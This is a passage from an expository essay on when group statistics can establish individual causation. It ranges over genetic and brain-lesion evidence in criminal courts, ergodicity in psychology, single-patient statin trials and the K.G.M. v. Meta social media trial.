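Other experts turned population figures into statements about defendants. In the Missouri case *State v. Driskill*, a psychiatrist who had never interviewed the defendant told the jury that a person with the variant and a history of abuse is 4.6 times as likely to commit violent acts as someone with neither. In the appeal of a US marine named Duran, this became "460% more likely", which would mean 5.6 times as likely. Both versions compare people who have both factors with other people, so they do not separate the gene's contribution from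 the abuse's.

Some defendants did not belong to the group the research describes. One defendant, Colbert, cited the variant, but neither his mother nor his medical records confirmed that anyone had maltreated him. In Italy, appeal courts shortened two defendants' sentences after hearing about the variant. One was a man with schizophrenia whose lawyers had not alleged childhood abuse. The other was a woman, although most studies of women had found little effect or the opposite effect. Both courts also had psychiatric evidence, which may have influenced them more.

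### When the law asks about a class

Framework evidence is enough when the legal question is about a group. The US Supreme Court decided three such cases about offenders under 18 between 2005 and 2012. Behavioural research and brain imaging had shown that adolescents are on average less mature than adults, and that the brain keeps developing into the early twenties. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the Court held that the Constitution forbids the death penalty for anyone who was under 18 at the time of the crime. In *Graham v. Florida* (2010), it forbade life without parole for offenders under 18 who had not killed anyone.

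The research does not show that every 17-year-old is less mature than every adult, but the Court's ruling did not depend on how mature Christopher Simmons was. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that even expert psychologists have difficulty telling young offenders who are going through a passing immaturity from the rare ones who are permanently corrupt. Because courts could not reliably identify the few who might deserve the death penalty, he preferred to exempt everyone who was under 18 at the time of the crime. He acknowledged that this age limit was somewhat arbitrary.

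This is close to Justice Brennan's dissent in *McCleskey*. The 1987 majority treated the uncertainty about individuals as a reason to reject the defendant's claim, but the 2005 majority saw it as grounds for protecting the whole class.

In *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down laws that made life without parole automatic for young murderers, but it let judges impose that sentence case by case. This gives lawyers a reason to call experts to testify that a particular boy was immature, or unusually mature, when he killed. The Network thinks that science cannot yet support either opinion, because no brain scan or psychological test shows how mature a person is. A court can still hear from the boy's family, his friends or the police. In *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021), the Court held that a judge need not formally find a young murderer permanently incorrigible before imposing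 life without parole.

### A tumour that came back

In 2003 the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a patient whose own history gave much better evidence of a cause. The man, a 40-year-old schoolteacher, had begun to collect child pornography and make sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. A court convicted him and let him enter a treatment programme instead of prison, but the programme expelled him because he kept propositioning people there. Shortly before his sentencing, he went to hospital with a headache and said he was afraid he would rape his landlady.

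A scan showed a large tumour pressing on his right orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that helps people control their impulses. Surgeons removed the tumour, and the urges stopped. He completed a treatment programme and after some months went home to his family. Later the headaches came back, and he secretly began to collect pornography again. Another scan showed that the tumour had regrown, and surgeons operated a second time.

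Statistics about other patients can only estimate what this man would have done without the tumour, but after the first operation his doctors could observe how he behaved without it. The same comparison underlies trials in which doctors repeatedly give one patient a drug and withdraw it. His history is also what Enoch and his co-authors call sensitive evidence, because if the tumour had played no part in his behaviour, removing it would probably not have stopped the urges, and they would probably not have returned when it regrew.

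Parts of the sequence have other possible explanations. The first improvement followed a conviction and the threat of prison as well as an operation, so legal pressure might have changed his behaviour. Legal pressure explains the relapse less well, since he was back with his family and had a great deal to lose. Coincidence is also possible, because doctors are more likely to publish a striking case than one in which surgery changed nothing, but it would have to account for both the improvement and the relapse.

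The tumour's effect is less clear. The man had been interested in pornography long before, though he denied any earlier attraction to children. The tumour may have created a new desire or weakened his control over one he already had. The sequence of events also does not show that he was unable to act differently. He hid what he was doing and knew that it was wrong, so a court could accept that the tumour caused his offences and still hold him responsible for them.

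Charles Whitman's case has no such sequence. He killed 16 people in Texas in 1966 and left a note asking for an autopsy to find a physical cause of his violent urges. The doctors found a small tumour pressing on his amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear and aggression. The review *Forensic neuropathology* (2026) notes that most of the experts involved still said no one could establish a link to the killings. They could not remove the tumour and see whether the urges went away. Waldroup's variant presents the same problem, because he never lived without it.

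### Lesions in people who began to offend

Researchers have since collected cases of people who turned to crime after damage to one part of the brain. Brain scans of convicted criminals often show abnormalities, but these could be a cause of their behaviour, a result of how they live, or irrelevant. When a person with no criminal record starts to offend after a stroke, we at least know that the offending didn't cause the damage.

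Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Brain lesions and criminal behavior linked to moral decision-making network* (2017) describes the first systematic attempt to map brain lesions associated with criminal behaviour, by the neurologist Ryan Darby and colleagues. The lesions were in widely different places, so Darby's team used a wiring diagram of the human brain to look for what the lesions had in common. They were connected to a network involved in moral and value-based decisions.

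A 2025 study by Christopher Filley, Isaiah Kletenik and colleagues looked at the brain's white matter, the bundles of fibres that carry signals between regions. It compared 17 people who began to offend after a brain injury with 706 people whose injuries had caused other symptoms, such as memory loss or depression (Kelley, 2025, *Study finds link between brain injury and criminal behavior*). The offenders' injuries most often affected the right uncinate fasciculus, a tract that connects the amygdala with the orbitofrontal cortex.

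The largest collection so far, in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression finds two distinct network injury* (Miller, Lu and colleagues, 2026), compares 61 published cases of aggression after brain injury with 716 lesions that had caused other symptoms. The aggressive patients fell into two groups according to the brain networks their lesions were connected to. In the larger group, 25 of 47 had committed a reported crime, compared with 5 of 14 in the smaller one. With so few patients, chance could easily produce that difference. Some of the crimes, such as petty theft, were also not violent.

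These findings are less independent than they look, since 29 of the 61 patients had already appeared in an earlier study of criminal behaviour. Miller and colleagues also inferred each patient's damaged connections from the average connections of 1,000 healthy young adults, because nobody had scanned the patients' brain connections before their injuries. They acknowledge that the connections damaged in a particular patient may have differed from this group average.

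None of the three studies can show what share of people with such lesions never offend, because each began with patients whose behaviour had already changed and then looked at where the damage was. If 12 of 17 offenders had damage to a certain tract, compared with 71 of 706 other patients, the odds of such damage would be about 21 times as high among the offenders. But the researchers gathered their 17 offenders from decades of medical literature, so the figures would be the same whether one in ten people with that damage turned to crime or one in ten thousand. Miller and colleagues say only that not everyone with a frontal lobe injury becomes aggressive.

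A judge needs that share to assess whether a patient is dangerous. To decide whether a lesion caused a past crime, the judge would need the relative risk, which these studies also do not provide. Their comparison patients all had brain injuries with other known effects, so the comparison does not show how often people would offend without the damage. Doctors may also have written up patients because the lesion seemed to explain the crime, which would exaggerate the link.

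### For and against hearing it at sentencing

Lawyers have had more success with genetic evidence at sentencing. McSwiggan and colleagues found that judges admitted it in four of five such cases. American defendants facing the death penalty have a constitutional right to present mitigating evidence, meaning anything about them or the crime that might justify a lighter sentence. This evidence does not have to excuse the crime or prove that the defendant could not help it.

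This is a good reason to admit framework evidence. A juror may reasonably think that someone deserves less blame if self-control was harder for him than for most people, even if it was not impossible. The evidence can also help a jury understand childhood abuse, which courts already accept as mitigation. A prosecutor may point out that the defendant's brother suffered the same abuse and never hurt anyone. If the Dunedin finding holds up, an expert could reply that people differ in how abuse affects them, partly because of their genes. A man named Bourassa murdered a woman in a church. His jury heard about the variant and prolonged sexual abuse and chose life imprisonment instead of death, though the gene may not have been the reason.

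The law professor Stephen Morse objects that finding a cause of someone's behaviour does not excuse it, because everything people do has causes, including the acts for which we hold them fully responsible. On this view, responsibility depends on how well the defendant could reason and control himself, and a genetic test measures neither ability. Between 30% and 40% of white people carry the low-activity variant, so if it reduced blame by itself, it would do so for about a third of white male defendants.

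Another objection is that the test may add nothing to what a jury can learn from the defendant's life. If witnesses describe decades of uncontrolled rages, the jury has direct evidence of poor self-control whatever his genotype. If he has always been calm, the variant is weak evidence that he could not control himself on one occasion. Genetic evidence is most useful when his history is ambiguous, but that is also when the size of the variant's effect matters most, and researchers have not established it.

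The evidence can also hurt the defendant. A jury may conclude that a man with a permanent disposition to violence will always be dangerous. In an experiment with American trial judges, those who read about the variant imposed slightly shorter sentences. German judges who read the same case ordered involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation, with no fixed end, more often when it included the genetic evidence (23% against 6%). In surveys of the American public, such evidence did not change views about guilt or punishment, though in some it made people more afraid of the accused.

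## Psychological findings across people, tested within single persons

*Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018) reports, from an online test of 168,000 volunteers, that people who type fast make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly. Yet anyone who has typed in a hurry knows that speeding up brings more mistakes. The methodologist Ellen Hamaker uses typing to warn researchers that a pattern across people can be the reverse of the pattern within each person. The invented figures below, which count errors per 100 words, show how both patterns can hold at once.

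| Typist | Taking care | Usual speed | In a hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 20 words a minute, 7 errors | 30 words a minute, 8 errors | 40 words a minute, 9 errors |
| Clerk | 50 words a minute, 4 errors | 60 words a minute, 5 errors | 70 words a minute, 6 errors |
| Secretary | 80 words a minute, 1 error | 90 words a minute, 2 errors | 100 words a minute, 3 errors |

Errors fall by one for every extra ten words a minute in the column for usual speeds, but rise by one for the same increase within each row. A manager who knew only the column would expect the beginner to make 7 errors at 40 words a minute, but he makes 9.

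Practice accounts for the difference. Over the years it makes a typist both faster and more accurate, so it confounds the comparison between typists. During one afternoon, a typist's skill hardly changes, and only how much she hurries varies. Her average misleads the manager about her separate attempts in the same way that Robinson's state-level figures misled readers about the states' residents.

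The correlation across all nine measurements, ignoring who typed what, is −0.8. Its sign comes from the covariance, the average product of each measurement's distances from the mean speed and the mean number of errors. Here the covariance is −53.3, the sum of −60 from the differences between the typists' averages and +6.7 from each typist's variation around her own average. A survey that measures each person once mixes these two parts, and separating them requires measuring the same people again.

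Psychologists often rely on such surveys. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) complain that experimenters often hypothesize about individuals but report only group results. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* gives a medical example. People with mood disorders have higher levels of the hormone cortisol on average, but when researchers followed 30 individuals over time, the link between mood and cortisol differed greatly between them.

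### When one person's history matches a survey

In 2004 the psychologist Peter Molenaar argued that group results describe individuals only if the process being studied is ergodic, a term from physics meaning that statistics taken across people at one time match those taken across time in one person. *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* illustrates this with a spreadsheet with 100 people as rows and 100 occasions as columns. If the process is ergodic, any row has the same mean and spread as any column. If smoking were ergodic and 20% of a population smoked, every member would be a smoker for 20% of their life.

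Findings across people can be assumed to hold within each person only if everyone follows the same process, which Molenaar calls homogeneity, and the statistical properties of that process stay the same over time, which he calls stationarity. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) gives examples of how each condition can fail. Pupils learning calculus usually become less frustrated as they improve, so their frustration is not stationary. And when schoolchildren feel in control of a task, some try harder while others relax, so a teacher who boosted every child's sense of control would help some and not others.

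Homogeneity can fail even when a cause affects everyone equally. In another of their examples, a drink lowers everyone's anxiety by the same amount, but anxious people drink more. A survey on a single evening would find that people who had drunk more were more anxious. The process is not ergodic because people differ in their average anxiety and average drinking.

Ergodicity would not establish a cause either. If poor sleep makes a woman both gloomy and worried, the two feelings will rise and fall together even if neither affects the other.

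### Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus: six datasets

In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) reanalysed six published datasets from the United States and the Netherlands. In five of them, people had rated their feelings one to ten times a day for six to 100 days. The sixth contained about 925 readings per person of heart rate and respiratory sinus arrhythmia, the variation in heart rate that accompanies breathing.

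The researchers used every reading twice. Each person's readings over the month formed a time series. Everyone's first readings also formed one cross-section, their second readings another, and so on. The researchers could then compare, say, 78 people followed over time with 78 snapshots of the same people.

For 14 of the 15 variables, the average within persons was within 7% of the average across persons. This is weaker support for group research than it sounds, because it doesn't show that any one person's average is close to the group's. In a complete grid of numbers with one row per person, the average of the row averages always equals the average of the column averages, however much the rows differ.

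The standard deviation, a measure of how far readings typically lie from their average, was 7.85 times as large within persons as across them. But the two standard deviations do not appear to measure the same thing. The across-person figure for heart rate is 1.82 beats a minute, around an average of 67.8. If that were the spread among people, about 95% of them would have had a heart rate between 64 and 72 at any given moment, which is far too narrow. The figure appears to be the spread of the averages of the 69 snapshots, which vary much less than people do.

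The correlations are more informative. The table gives their standard deviations in brackets, across people in the third column and across snapshots in the fourth.

| People followed over time | Pair of measures | Average correlation within a person | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78, of whom 43 had an anxiety disorder or depression | Low mood and loss of pleasure | 0.47 (0.23) | 0.75 (0.07) |
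| The same 78 | Low mood and worry | 0.40 (0.22) | 0.71 (0.08) |
| The same 78 | Fear and avoidance | 0.23 (0.23) | 0.46 (0.11) |
| 69, most with post-traumatic stress or panic disorder | Heart rate and respiratory sinus arrhythmia | −0.35 (0.22) | −0.39 (0.08) |
| 83 with personality disorders | Positive and negative feelings | 0.05 (0.23) | 0.01 (0.09) |
| 63 in a trial of an antidepressant | Positive and negative feelings | −0.33 (0.28) | −0.26 (0.07) |
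| 64 in a trial of mindfulness therapy | Positive and negative feelings | −0.58 (0.21) | −0.50 (0.09) |
| 535 Dutch volunteers | Positive and negative feelings, calm kinds | −0.46 (0.21) | −0.66 (0.07) |
| The same 535 | Positive and negative feelings, excited kinds | −0.39 (0.22) | −0.43 (0.08) |

Fisher and colleagues judged that the two averages agreed in four of the nine comparisons. They counted heart rate as a disagreement because the within-person figure shrank to −0.18 once they removed the influence of earlier readings on later ones.

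The largest gaps are in the group that mixed patients with 35 healthy people. Depressed patients are gloomier and more worried than healthy people on almost any day, which raises the correlation in every snapshot but does not affect how closely one patient's worry follows her mood. The three groups drawn only from patients show gaps of 0.08 or less on every measure of feelings. However, mixing patients with healthy people cannot fully explain the gaps, because the Dutch volunteers show a gap of 0.20 for calm feelings and only 0.04 for excited ones.

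Individuals differ even where the averages agree. Among the people with personality disorders, the correlation between good and bad feelings was close to zero both across people and, on average, within each person. If every person's true correlation had been exactly zero, chance would have spread the 83 estimates by about 0.10, because each came from only about 94 reports. The actual spread was 0.23, so some of these people evidently had fewer bad feelings on days with more good ones, while others had more of both.

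Fisher and colleagues emphasise that correlations varied two to four times as much between individuals as between snapshots of the group. That ratio exaggerates the problem, because snapshots of a larger group would vary less and so raise the ratio, even if individuals differed no more. The range across individuals is a better guide. For low mood and worry, individual correlations ran from −0.11 to 0.89, so the group's 0.71 would be a poor guess for many patients.

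It is less clear how a therapist should use such a range. Treatments for phobias assume that patients who stop avoiding what they fear will come to fear it less. For some people in the study, fear and avoidance were unrelated, and Fisher and colleagues want researchers to test whether the treatment fails for them. It might still work. A man who successfully avoids dogs may feel little fear on the days he avoids them most, which would hide the link in his ratings even if avoidance keeps him afraid of dogs.

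### Adolf and Fried's weaker condition

Fisher and colleagues wrote that group findings apply to individuals "only" if the process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried objected to the word "only" in their 2019 reply, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*. Ergodicity would guarantee that every statistic carries over from the group to the individual, but a researcher usually needs only one statistic to do so.

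They instead propose "conditional equivalence", an idea they credit to *Towards a Unified Framework for the Study of Between-Person and Within-Person Structures* (Voelkle et al., 2014). The two levels need to match only after researchers account for how people differ from one another or change over time. The typists meet this condition because all three rows become identical once we subtract each typist's average speed and errors. What we learn about the clerk's haste therefore applies to the beginner too.

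The condition is hard to check because researchers must know which differences to account for. Adolf and Fried point out that an experiment can partly account for them by design, because random assignment deals with unmeasured differences between people. The result then describes the effect on the average person, if the effect is stable over time. But as with Ann's drug, the same average can come from very different mixes of people harmed and people protected.

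Some critics go much further than Fisher and colleagues. *Statistics is not measurement*, for example, treats differences between people as uninformative about change within them, on the grounds that living things develop and therefore cannot be ergodic. That conclusion does not follow. Without ergodicity, group results are not guaranteed to match results within individuals, but the two may still be close, as they were for feelings in the three patient groups.

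### When group estimates carry over

Recent studies suggest that whether findings across people hold within single persons depends on what researchers measure and over how long. *Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) combined four studies of children in Greek-speaking schools. The broadest tested 425 children and teenagers aged about 4 to 17 twice, a year apart. Children largely kept their rank in deductive reasoning (a correlation of 0.86 between the two tests) but not in attention (0.30). How abilities went together across children partly resembled how those abilities changed together over the year.

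The resemblance weakened over longer periods. In a study with three yearly tests, the relations among abilities stayed very stable across the group, but the children who changed broadly in the first year were not the ones who did so in the second. In another study, children aged 5 to 7 received 30 sessions of attention training, and their skills were much less closely linked within a child than across children. Some of the paper's other analyses use a statistical model to extend two real tests to ten. Demetriou and colleagues warn that this can make development look more orderly than it is, so the results from real tests deserve more weight.

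In one brain-imaging study, a pattern across people tended to reverse within individuals. In *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) analysed brain scans of 4,423 young people from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study. During the scans, participants pressed a button when an arrow appeared, unless a stop signal followed. Those who could stop themselves faster had more activity in many frontal and parietal regions. But from trial to trial, a person's activity in such regions tended to be higher when that person was slower to stop.

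Withheld responses can't be timed, so Mistry and colleagues estimated stopping times with a model of the task. Reaction times on ordinary trials, which they could observe directly, also had opposite relations to activity in several brain areas across and within people. Part of this contrast may come from the measures, because the researchers used the difference in activity between stopping and responding to compare people, but the signal on each trial to study changes within a person.

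The within-person results are also averages over thousands of people, and they combine two further groups with different patterns. As time passed without a stop signal, 1,936 participants increasingly expected one, while the other 2,487 expected it less. In half of the brain networks, slower stopping went with more activity in one group and less in the other. Even within the second group, the average effect in one key network was only about 0.3 standard deviations. If people's values follow a bell curve, nearly four in ten of that group would show an effect in the opposite direction, though noise in the scans would account for some of them.

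Following people over time is therefore not enough to understand one individual if researchers then average everyone's data. A correlation from one person's history also does not show what would happen if someone intervened.

### Randomising one person's months

In a single-person trial, often called an N-of-1 trial, researchers randomly assign treatments to one patient's days, weeks or months, rather than to different people as in an ordinary trial. The patient switches several times between the drug and an identical-looking placebo, without knowing which she is taking, and records her symptoms throughout. Her symptoms on the placebo show how she fares without the drug, so she serves as her own comparison group.

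Suppose she has four months on the drug and four on the placebo, in random order. There are 70 ways to choose which four months get the drug. If the drug has no effect on her, the chance that her four worst months are exactly the four on the drug is 1 in 70, or 1.4%. A doctor who saw that pattern would have good evidence that the drug affects this patient, without data on anyone else.

The random order matters because the experiments patients already run on themselves are misleading. They tend to stop a tablet when they feel worst and restart it when they feel well. Symptoms that fluctuate on their own will usually improve after the worst days and worsen after the best ones, so the tablet seems to make them worse even if it does nothing.

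### SAMSON: statins, placebos and empty bottles

Statins lower cholesterol, but most people who start taking them stop, usually because of side effects. Trials with over 80,000 participants found no more symptoms on statins than on placebos, but a patient whose muscles ache may be an exception. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) describes SAMSON, a trial in which researchers at Imperial College London tested such patients individually.

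The participants were 60 people who had stopped taking statins because of symptoms that began within two weeks of starting them. Each received twelve bottles, to be used one per month in random order. Four contained atorvastatin, a common statin, four contained a placebo, and four were empty. Participants scored their symptoms daily in a phone app, from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst imaginable), and could stop a month's tablets early if they felt too ill. Forty-nine completed the year.

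| Kind of month | Average symptom score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No tablets | 8.0 | 4.7 to 11.3 |
| Placebo | 15.4 | 12.1 to 18.7 |
| Statin | 16.3 | 13.0 to 19.6 |

Taking a tablet roughly doubled the symptoms, with almost no difference between statin and placebo. The 0.9-point gap could easily be chance. The nocebo effect is harm that comes from expecting harm. Howard and colleagues divided the increase on placebo by the increase on statins and concluded that this effect accounted for 90% of the symptoms.

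The empty bottles made that conclusion possible. If the trial had compared only statins with placebos, equal scores might have meant that participants ached all the time, even without tablets. *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* describes a larger British trial, StatinWISE, in which 200 patients alternated between two-month periods of statin and placebo, with no tablet-free months. Symptoms were similar on both, but the trial could not separate the nocebo effect from ordinary aches.

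SAMSON also casts doubt on the use of timing as evidence of cause, which judges and doctors find persuasive. Lord Rodger thought statistics might be enough if the claimant had also fallen ill immediately after taking the drug. In SAMSON, neither how sharply symptoms rose when people started a tablet nor how far they fell when people stopped helped to distinguish statins from placebos. Symptom scores fell by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when people stopped a statin and on 60% of those when they stopped a placebo. The timing correctly indicated that taking a tablet caused the symptoms, but not that the drug in it did. The same doubt applies less strongly to the schoolteacher's tumour, because his urges returned before a scan showed that it had regrown.

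### One participant's answer and the average of sixty

The 90% figure is a group average. The researchers had planned to calculate it separately for each participant, but some felt no worse on statins than on no tablets, or even felt better. Dividing by a near-zero increase gives absurd results, and the average of the individual ratios was 2.2, with a confidence interval from −62.3 to 66.7. On the advice of an independent statistician, they pooled everyone's scores before calculating the ratio.

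Pooling the participants' scores hides exceptions. If the statin itself added 18 points to the scores of three participants and nothing to those of the other 57, the average gap would still be 0.9 points. To find out whether a participant is one of those three, her doctor has to look at her own scores over the twelve months.

Those records point to different explanations for different people. Participant 53 had practically no symptoms in any month, so whatever had troubled this person on statins before had gone. Participant 10 had severe symptoms all year, with or without tablets. Participant 45 felt about equally bad on statins and placebos. Participant 40 had marked symptoms in two statin months but withdrew before trying a placebo, so the cause remained unclear.

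Four months of each kind is also a small sample. Among 60 people whom the drug did not affect, about one would by chance have worse symptoms in all four statin months than in any placebo month. A doctor who picked out the most striking chart could mistake that person for someone the drug does affect, and would need to repeat the test.

Participants discussed their own results with a doctor and a nurse, and six months after the trial half of them were back on statins. Ten of those who restarted had found tablets intolerable at some point during the trial. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have restarted without the discussion. Of the 25 who gave reasons for staying off statins, 18 still cited side effects.

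The trial does not show that statins are harmless. It tested one drug at one dose, and it left out people whose symptoms take longer than two weeks to appear. It also excluded anyone who had already suffered a dangerous reaction, such as rhabdomyolysis, in which muscle tissue breaks down.

### Effects that do not reverse and acts that do not recur

Single-person trials work for statins because the symptoms fade within days after the patient stops taking the tablets and return if the patient takes them again. Such a trial could not test whether asbestos caused a tumour or whether childhood abuse made someone violent. Psychotherapy is also difficult to test this way, because a patient cannot unlearn what therapy has taught her. Doctors also need a patient whose condition is fairly steady, or enough repeats to average out its fluctuations.

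Even an ideal trial measures how often an effect occurs, so it does not show what caused one occurrence. Suppose Ann takes a pill on randomly chosen days over several years, and gets a headache on 30% of the days with the pill and 12% of the days without it. The pill clearly gives her headaches. But if she asks about the headache she had one Tuesday after taking it, the probability that the pill caused it is somewhere between 60% and 100%, the same range that the trial of many people gave. Her own days are a better reference class than other people, but nobody can observe that Tuesday without the pill.

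The cause of a single past act is harder still to establish. Suppose a man blames a sleeping pill for an assault. Doctors could give him the pill on some nights and a placebo on others, in random order, and record how irritable he becomes. A clear difference would show that the pill can affect this man's temper, which is general causation in a population of one. It would not by itself show that the pill caused the assault, which happened during a particular quarrel, perhaps after he had been drinking. The trial could not recreate those conditions, and he may since have stopped drinking or become afraid of prison.

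## K.G.M. v. Meta: from studies of teenagers to one young woman's compulsive use

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury had to decide what Instagram and YouTube had done to one woman. The jury could not compare her childhood with one spent without them, the way doctors can compare the same patient's nights with and without a sleeping pill. Kaley, whom court papers call K.G.M., was 20. She said that she had become addicted to both platforms at a young age, and that this had contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's looks) and suicidal thoughts. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges in landmark social media* reports that the jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million.

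Thousands of young people, school districts and governments have sued social media companies over similar harms. K.G.M.'s case was the first to reach a jury. It was a bellwether, a test case that helps lawyers on both sides judge what the other claims are worth.

### Which experts a jury could hear

Judge Carolyn Kuhl oversees the California state cases. Before the first trial, the companies asked her to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' experts on general causation. Her ruling of 22 September, *Social Media Cases* (Los Angeles County Superior Court, 2025), excluded only one of them entirely. She let a second, the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar, testify that certain design features encourage excessive use, but not that social media causes mental illness.

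Kuhl wrote that experts on general causation do not have to say whether a product harmed a particular plaintiff, which is a question for the jury and for experts who know her history. This answered many of the companies' objections. They complained, for instance, that the experts grouped all the platforms together, and depression with eating disorders and self-harm. Kuhl replied that this might leave a plaintiff without enough proof against one company but did not make the experts' methods unreliable.

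California judges can exclude an expert's opinion only if it is speculative or does not follow from the material it is based on. They may not choose between rival experts. Kuhl relied on two appeal decisions that show how courts apply this rule. In the first, from 2023, an expert claimed that a diabetes drug caused heart failure. He relied on a single trial whose authors had warned that the finding might be a false positive, and he ignored studies that found no link. The appeals court agreed that a jury should not hear him.

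The second decision, from 2024, concerned a railway worker who breathed diesel exhaust and died of non-Hodgkin lymphoma. His son's expert estimated that such exposure causes about 2,900 to 3,900 extra cancers per million people, and concluded that the exposure was more likely than not a cause of the worker's lymphoma. The trial judge excluded the expert because no study had linked diesel exhaust to that disease. The appeals court reversed, holding that an expert does not need a study that already reached the same conclusion.

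This is hard to reconcile with the doubled-risk rule. About 2% of Americans develop non-Hodgkin lymphoma during their lives. Even if every extra cancer were a lymphoma, the exhaust would have raised the worker's risk by at most a fifth. By the Ninth Circuit's arithmetic, the chance that it caused his illness would then be at most about one in six. The California court ruled only that a jury could hear the expert, not that he was right.

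The expert Kuhl excluded, Lotte Rubæk, is a Danish psychologist who treats young people who harm themselves. Kuhl accepted that Rubæk could judge the causes of a patient's injuries, but found no reliable method behind her claims about young people in general. Rubæk had not reviewed the research systematically, so she was largely reasoning from individuals to the group. This can also mislead, because clinicians see the teenagers who got hurt and not those who use the same apps without trouble.

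### What the studies of teenagers show

The psychologist Jean Twenge, one of the plaintiffs' experts, relies on national trends, correlations, longitudinal studies and experiments. The trends come from surveys of American teenagers, in which loneliness and depressive symptoms rose suddenly in the early 2010s. Twenge argues that no other explanation fits the timing nearly as well as social media. But the trends are comparisons between years, so, like Robinson's comparisons between states, they cannot show that the teenagers who became depressed were the ones who used social media.

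In a correlational federal survey of high-school students, frequent users of social media had a 35% higher risk of persistent sadness than other students, and a 21% higher risk of seriously considering suicide. The paediatrician Dimitri Christakis, who cited these figures for the plaintiffs, conceded that sadness might lead teenagers to social media instead of the other way round. He thought it more likely that each increases the other. Even if social media caused the whole increase in sadness, a relative risk of 1.35 implies only that the chance it caused a particular frequent user's persistent sadness is at least 26%.

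Sceptics often cite a 2019 paper by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski. They found a correlation of −0.056 between hours on social media and well-being, which accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in teenagers' well-being, and thought it too small to matter. Twenge replies that it points the same way as other studies. A correlation that small can also correspond to a noticeable difference in risk. Suppose half of all teenagers are heavy users and one in ten is depressed. If the correlation between heavy use and depression were 0.056, 11.7% of heavy users would be depressed, compared with 8.3% of the others. If heavy use caused that gap, it would add 34 cases of depression for every 1,000 heavy users, which is a serious public health problem. But from these figures alone, we could conclude only that the chance it caused a particular depressed heavy user's depression was at least 29%.

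Longitudinal studies follow the same teenagers over time, so they can show whether heavy use comes before low mood. Twenge says that it does. But trouble at home could drive a child to her phone first and make her depressed later, even if the phone did her no harm. One Icelandic study that the plaintiffs' side cited says it is not known whether the link is causal, and that it might be too small to matter clinically.

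Random assignment deals with both problems. Twenge says that people assigned to give up or cut back on social media for at least two weeks become less lonely and less depressed. The average effects are small, though. In two very large experiments reported by Hunt Allcott and colleagues in 2025, American adults deactivated Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Compared with people who left for only one week, those who left Facebook improved by 0.06 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and those who left Instagram improved by 0.04. If everyone in a group improved by 0.04 standard deviations, the share who were depressed would fall from 10% to about 9.3%. Christopher Ferguson's 2024 meta-analysis of 27 experiments found an average effect of 0.09, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who work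 with Twenge, object that such averages include studies that lasted only a few days, when people may feel worse because they miss the apps.

People in these experiments also know whether they have quit. The psychiatrist Kara Bagot, another of the plaintiffs' experts, acknowledged that researchers can hardly hide this from them. The statin trial showed how much expectations can affect people's symptoms, so the experiments could exaggerate the harm. They could just as easily understate it, because an adult's six weeks away from an app may reveal little about what years of use do to a child.

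As in the statin trial, a tiny average effect could hide a much larger effect on a few people. Studies that question the same teenagers repeatedly suggest that individuals differ. Ine Beyens and colleagues (2020) asked Dutch teenagers about their mood and social media use six times a day for a week. After passive use, such as scrolling through other people's posts, 46% tended to feel better, 10% felt worse and 44% felt no different. With at most 42 reports from each teenager, chance must have put some of them in the wrong group, and feeling low after scrolling is much milder than depression. Still, the pattern fits the claim of Drew Cingel, a plaintiffs' expert on children and media, that a sizeable group of adolescents is susceptible. That would be enough for general causation, but a court would still have to find out whether K.G.M. belonged to that group.

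Kuhl held that an expert may infer causation from many studies even if each paper states that its own results cannot prove it. This is reasonable when the studies have different weaknesses. For example, reverse causation cannot explain the result of a randomised experiment, and participants' hopes about what a social media break will do cannot explain the result of a survey in which nobody took one. Pooling studies that share a weakness helps much less. If every survey fails to account for troubled families, a meta-analysis will make the estimate more precise but leave it biased. Ramin Mojtabai, a psychiatrist on the plaintiffs' side, conceded that pooling does not fix the flaws in individual studies, although he thought it made the overall result more reliable.

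Other scientists read the same literature differently. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in a 2024 report that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The neuroscientist Eva Telzer, another of the plaintiffs' experts, co-wrote a 2025 paper that described the associations between social media use and well-being as inconclusive. But in her deposition she said that the research as a whole, including recent experiments and within-person studies, now shows a causal link with depression. Kuhl left it to the companies' lawyers to question her about the difference.

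Taken together, the studies make it likely that social media harms some teenagers' mental health, and unlikely that it does great harm to the average one.

### The design of an app or the posts on it

The plaintiffs also had to show that a particular aspect of social media was to blame. A federal law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, generally protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. K.G.M. could therefore recover damages for harm from design features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications, but not for harm from the posts. The relevant comparison is between Instagram as it is and an Instagram with the same posts but different features.

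Almost none of the research makes that comparison. Most studies compare heavier users of social media with lighter users. When the companies' lawyers asked Bagot for a study that showed two groups the same posts with different features, she could not name one offhand and said that content and features are intertwined.

Kuhl thought that studies which ignore content tend to suggest that the harm comes from the design, regardless of content. That inference is weak. If Instagram harmed only the one in ten teenagers who see posts that glorify starvation, a study that measured hours of use but not content would still find that heavier users were worse off on average, even though the design by itself had hurt nobody. A platform could test directly whether the design causes harm by switching off notifications or endless scrolling for a random sample of users.

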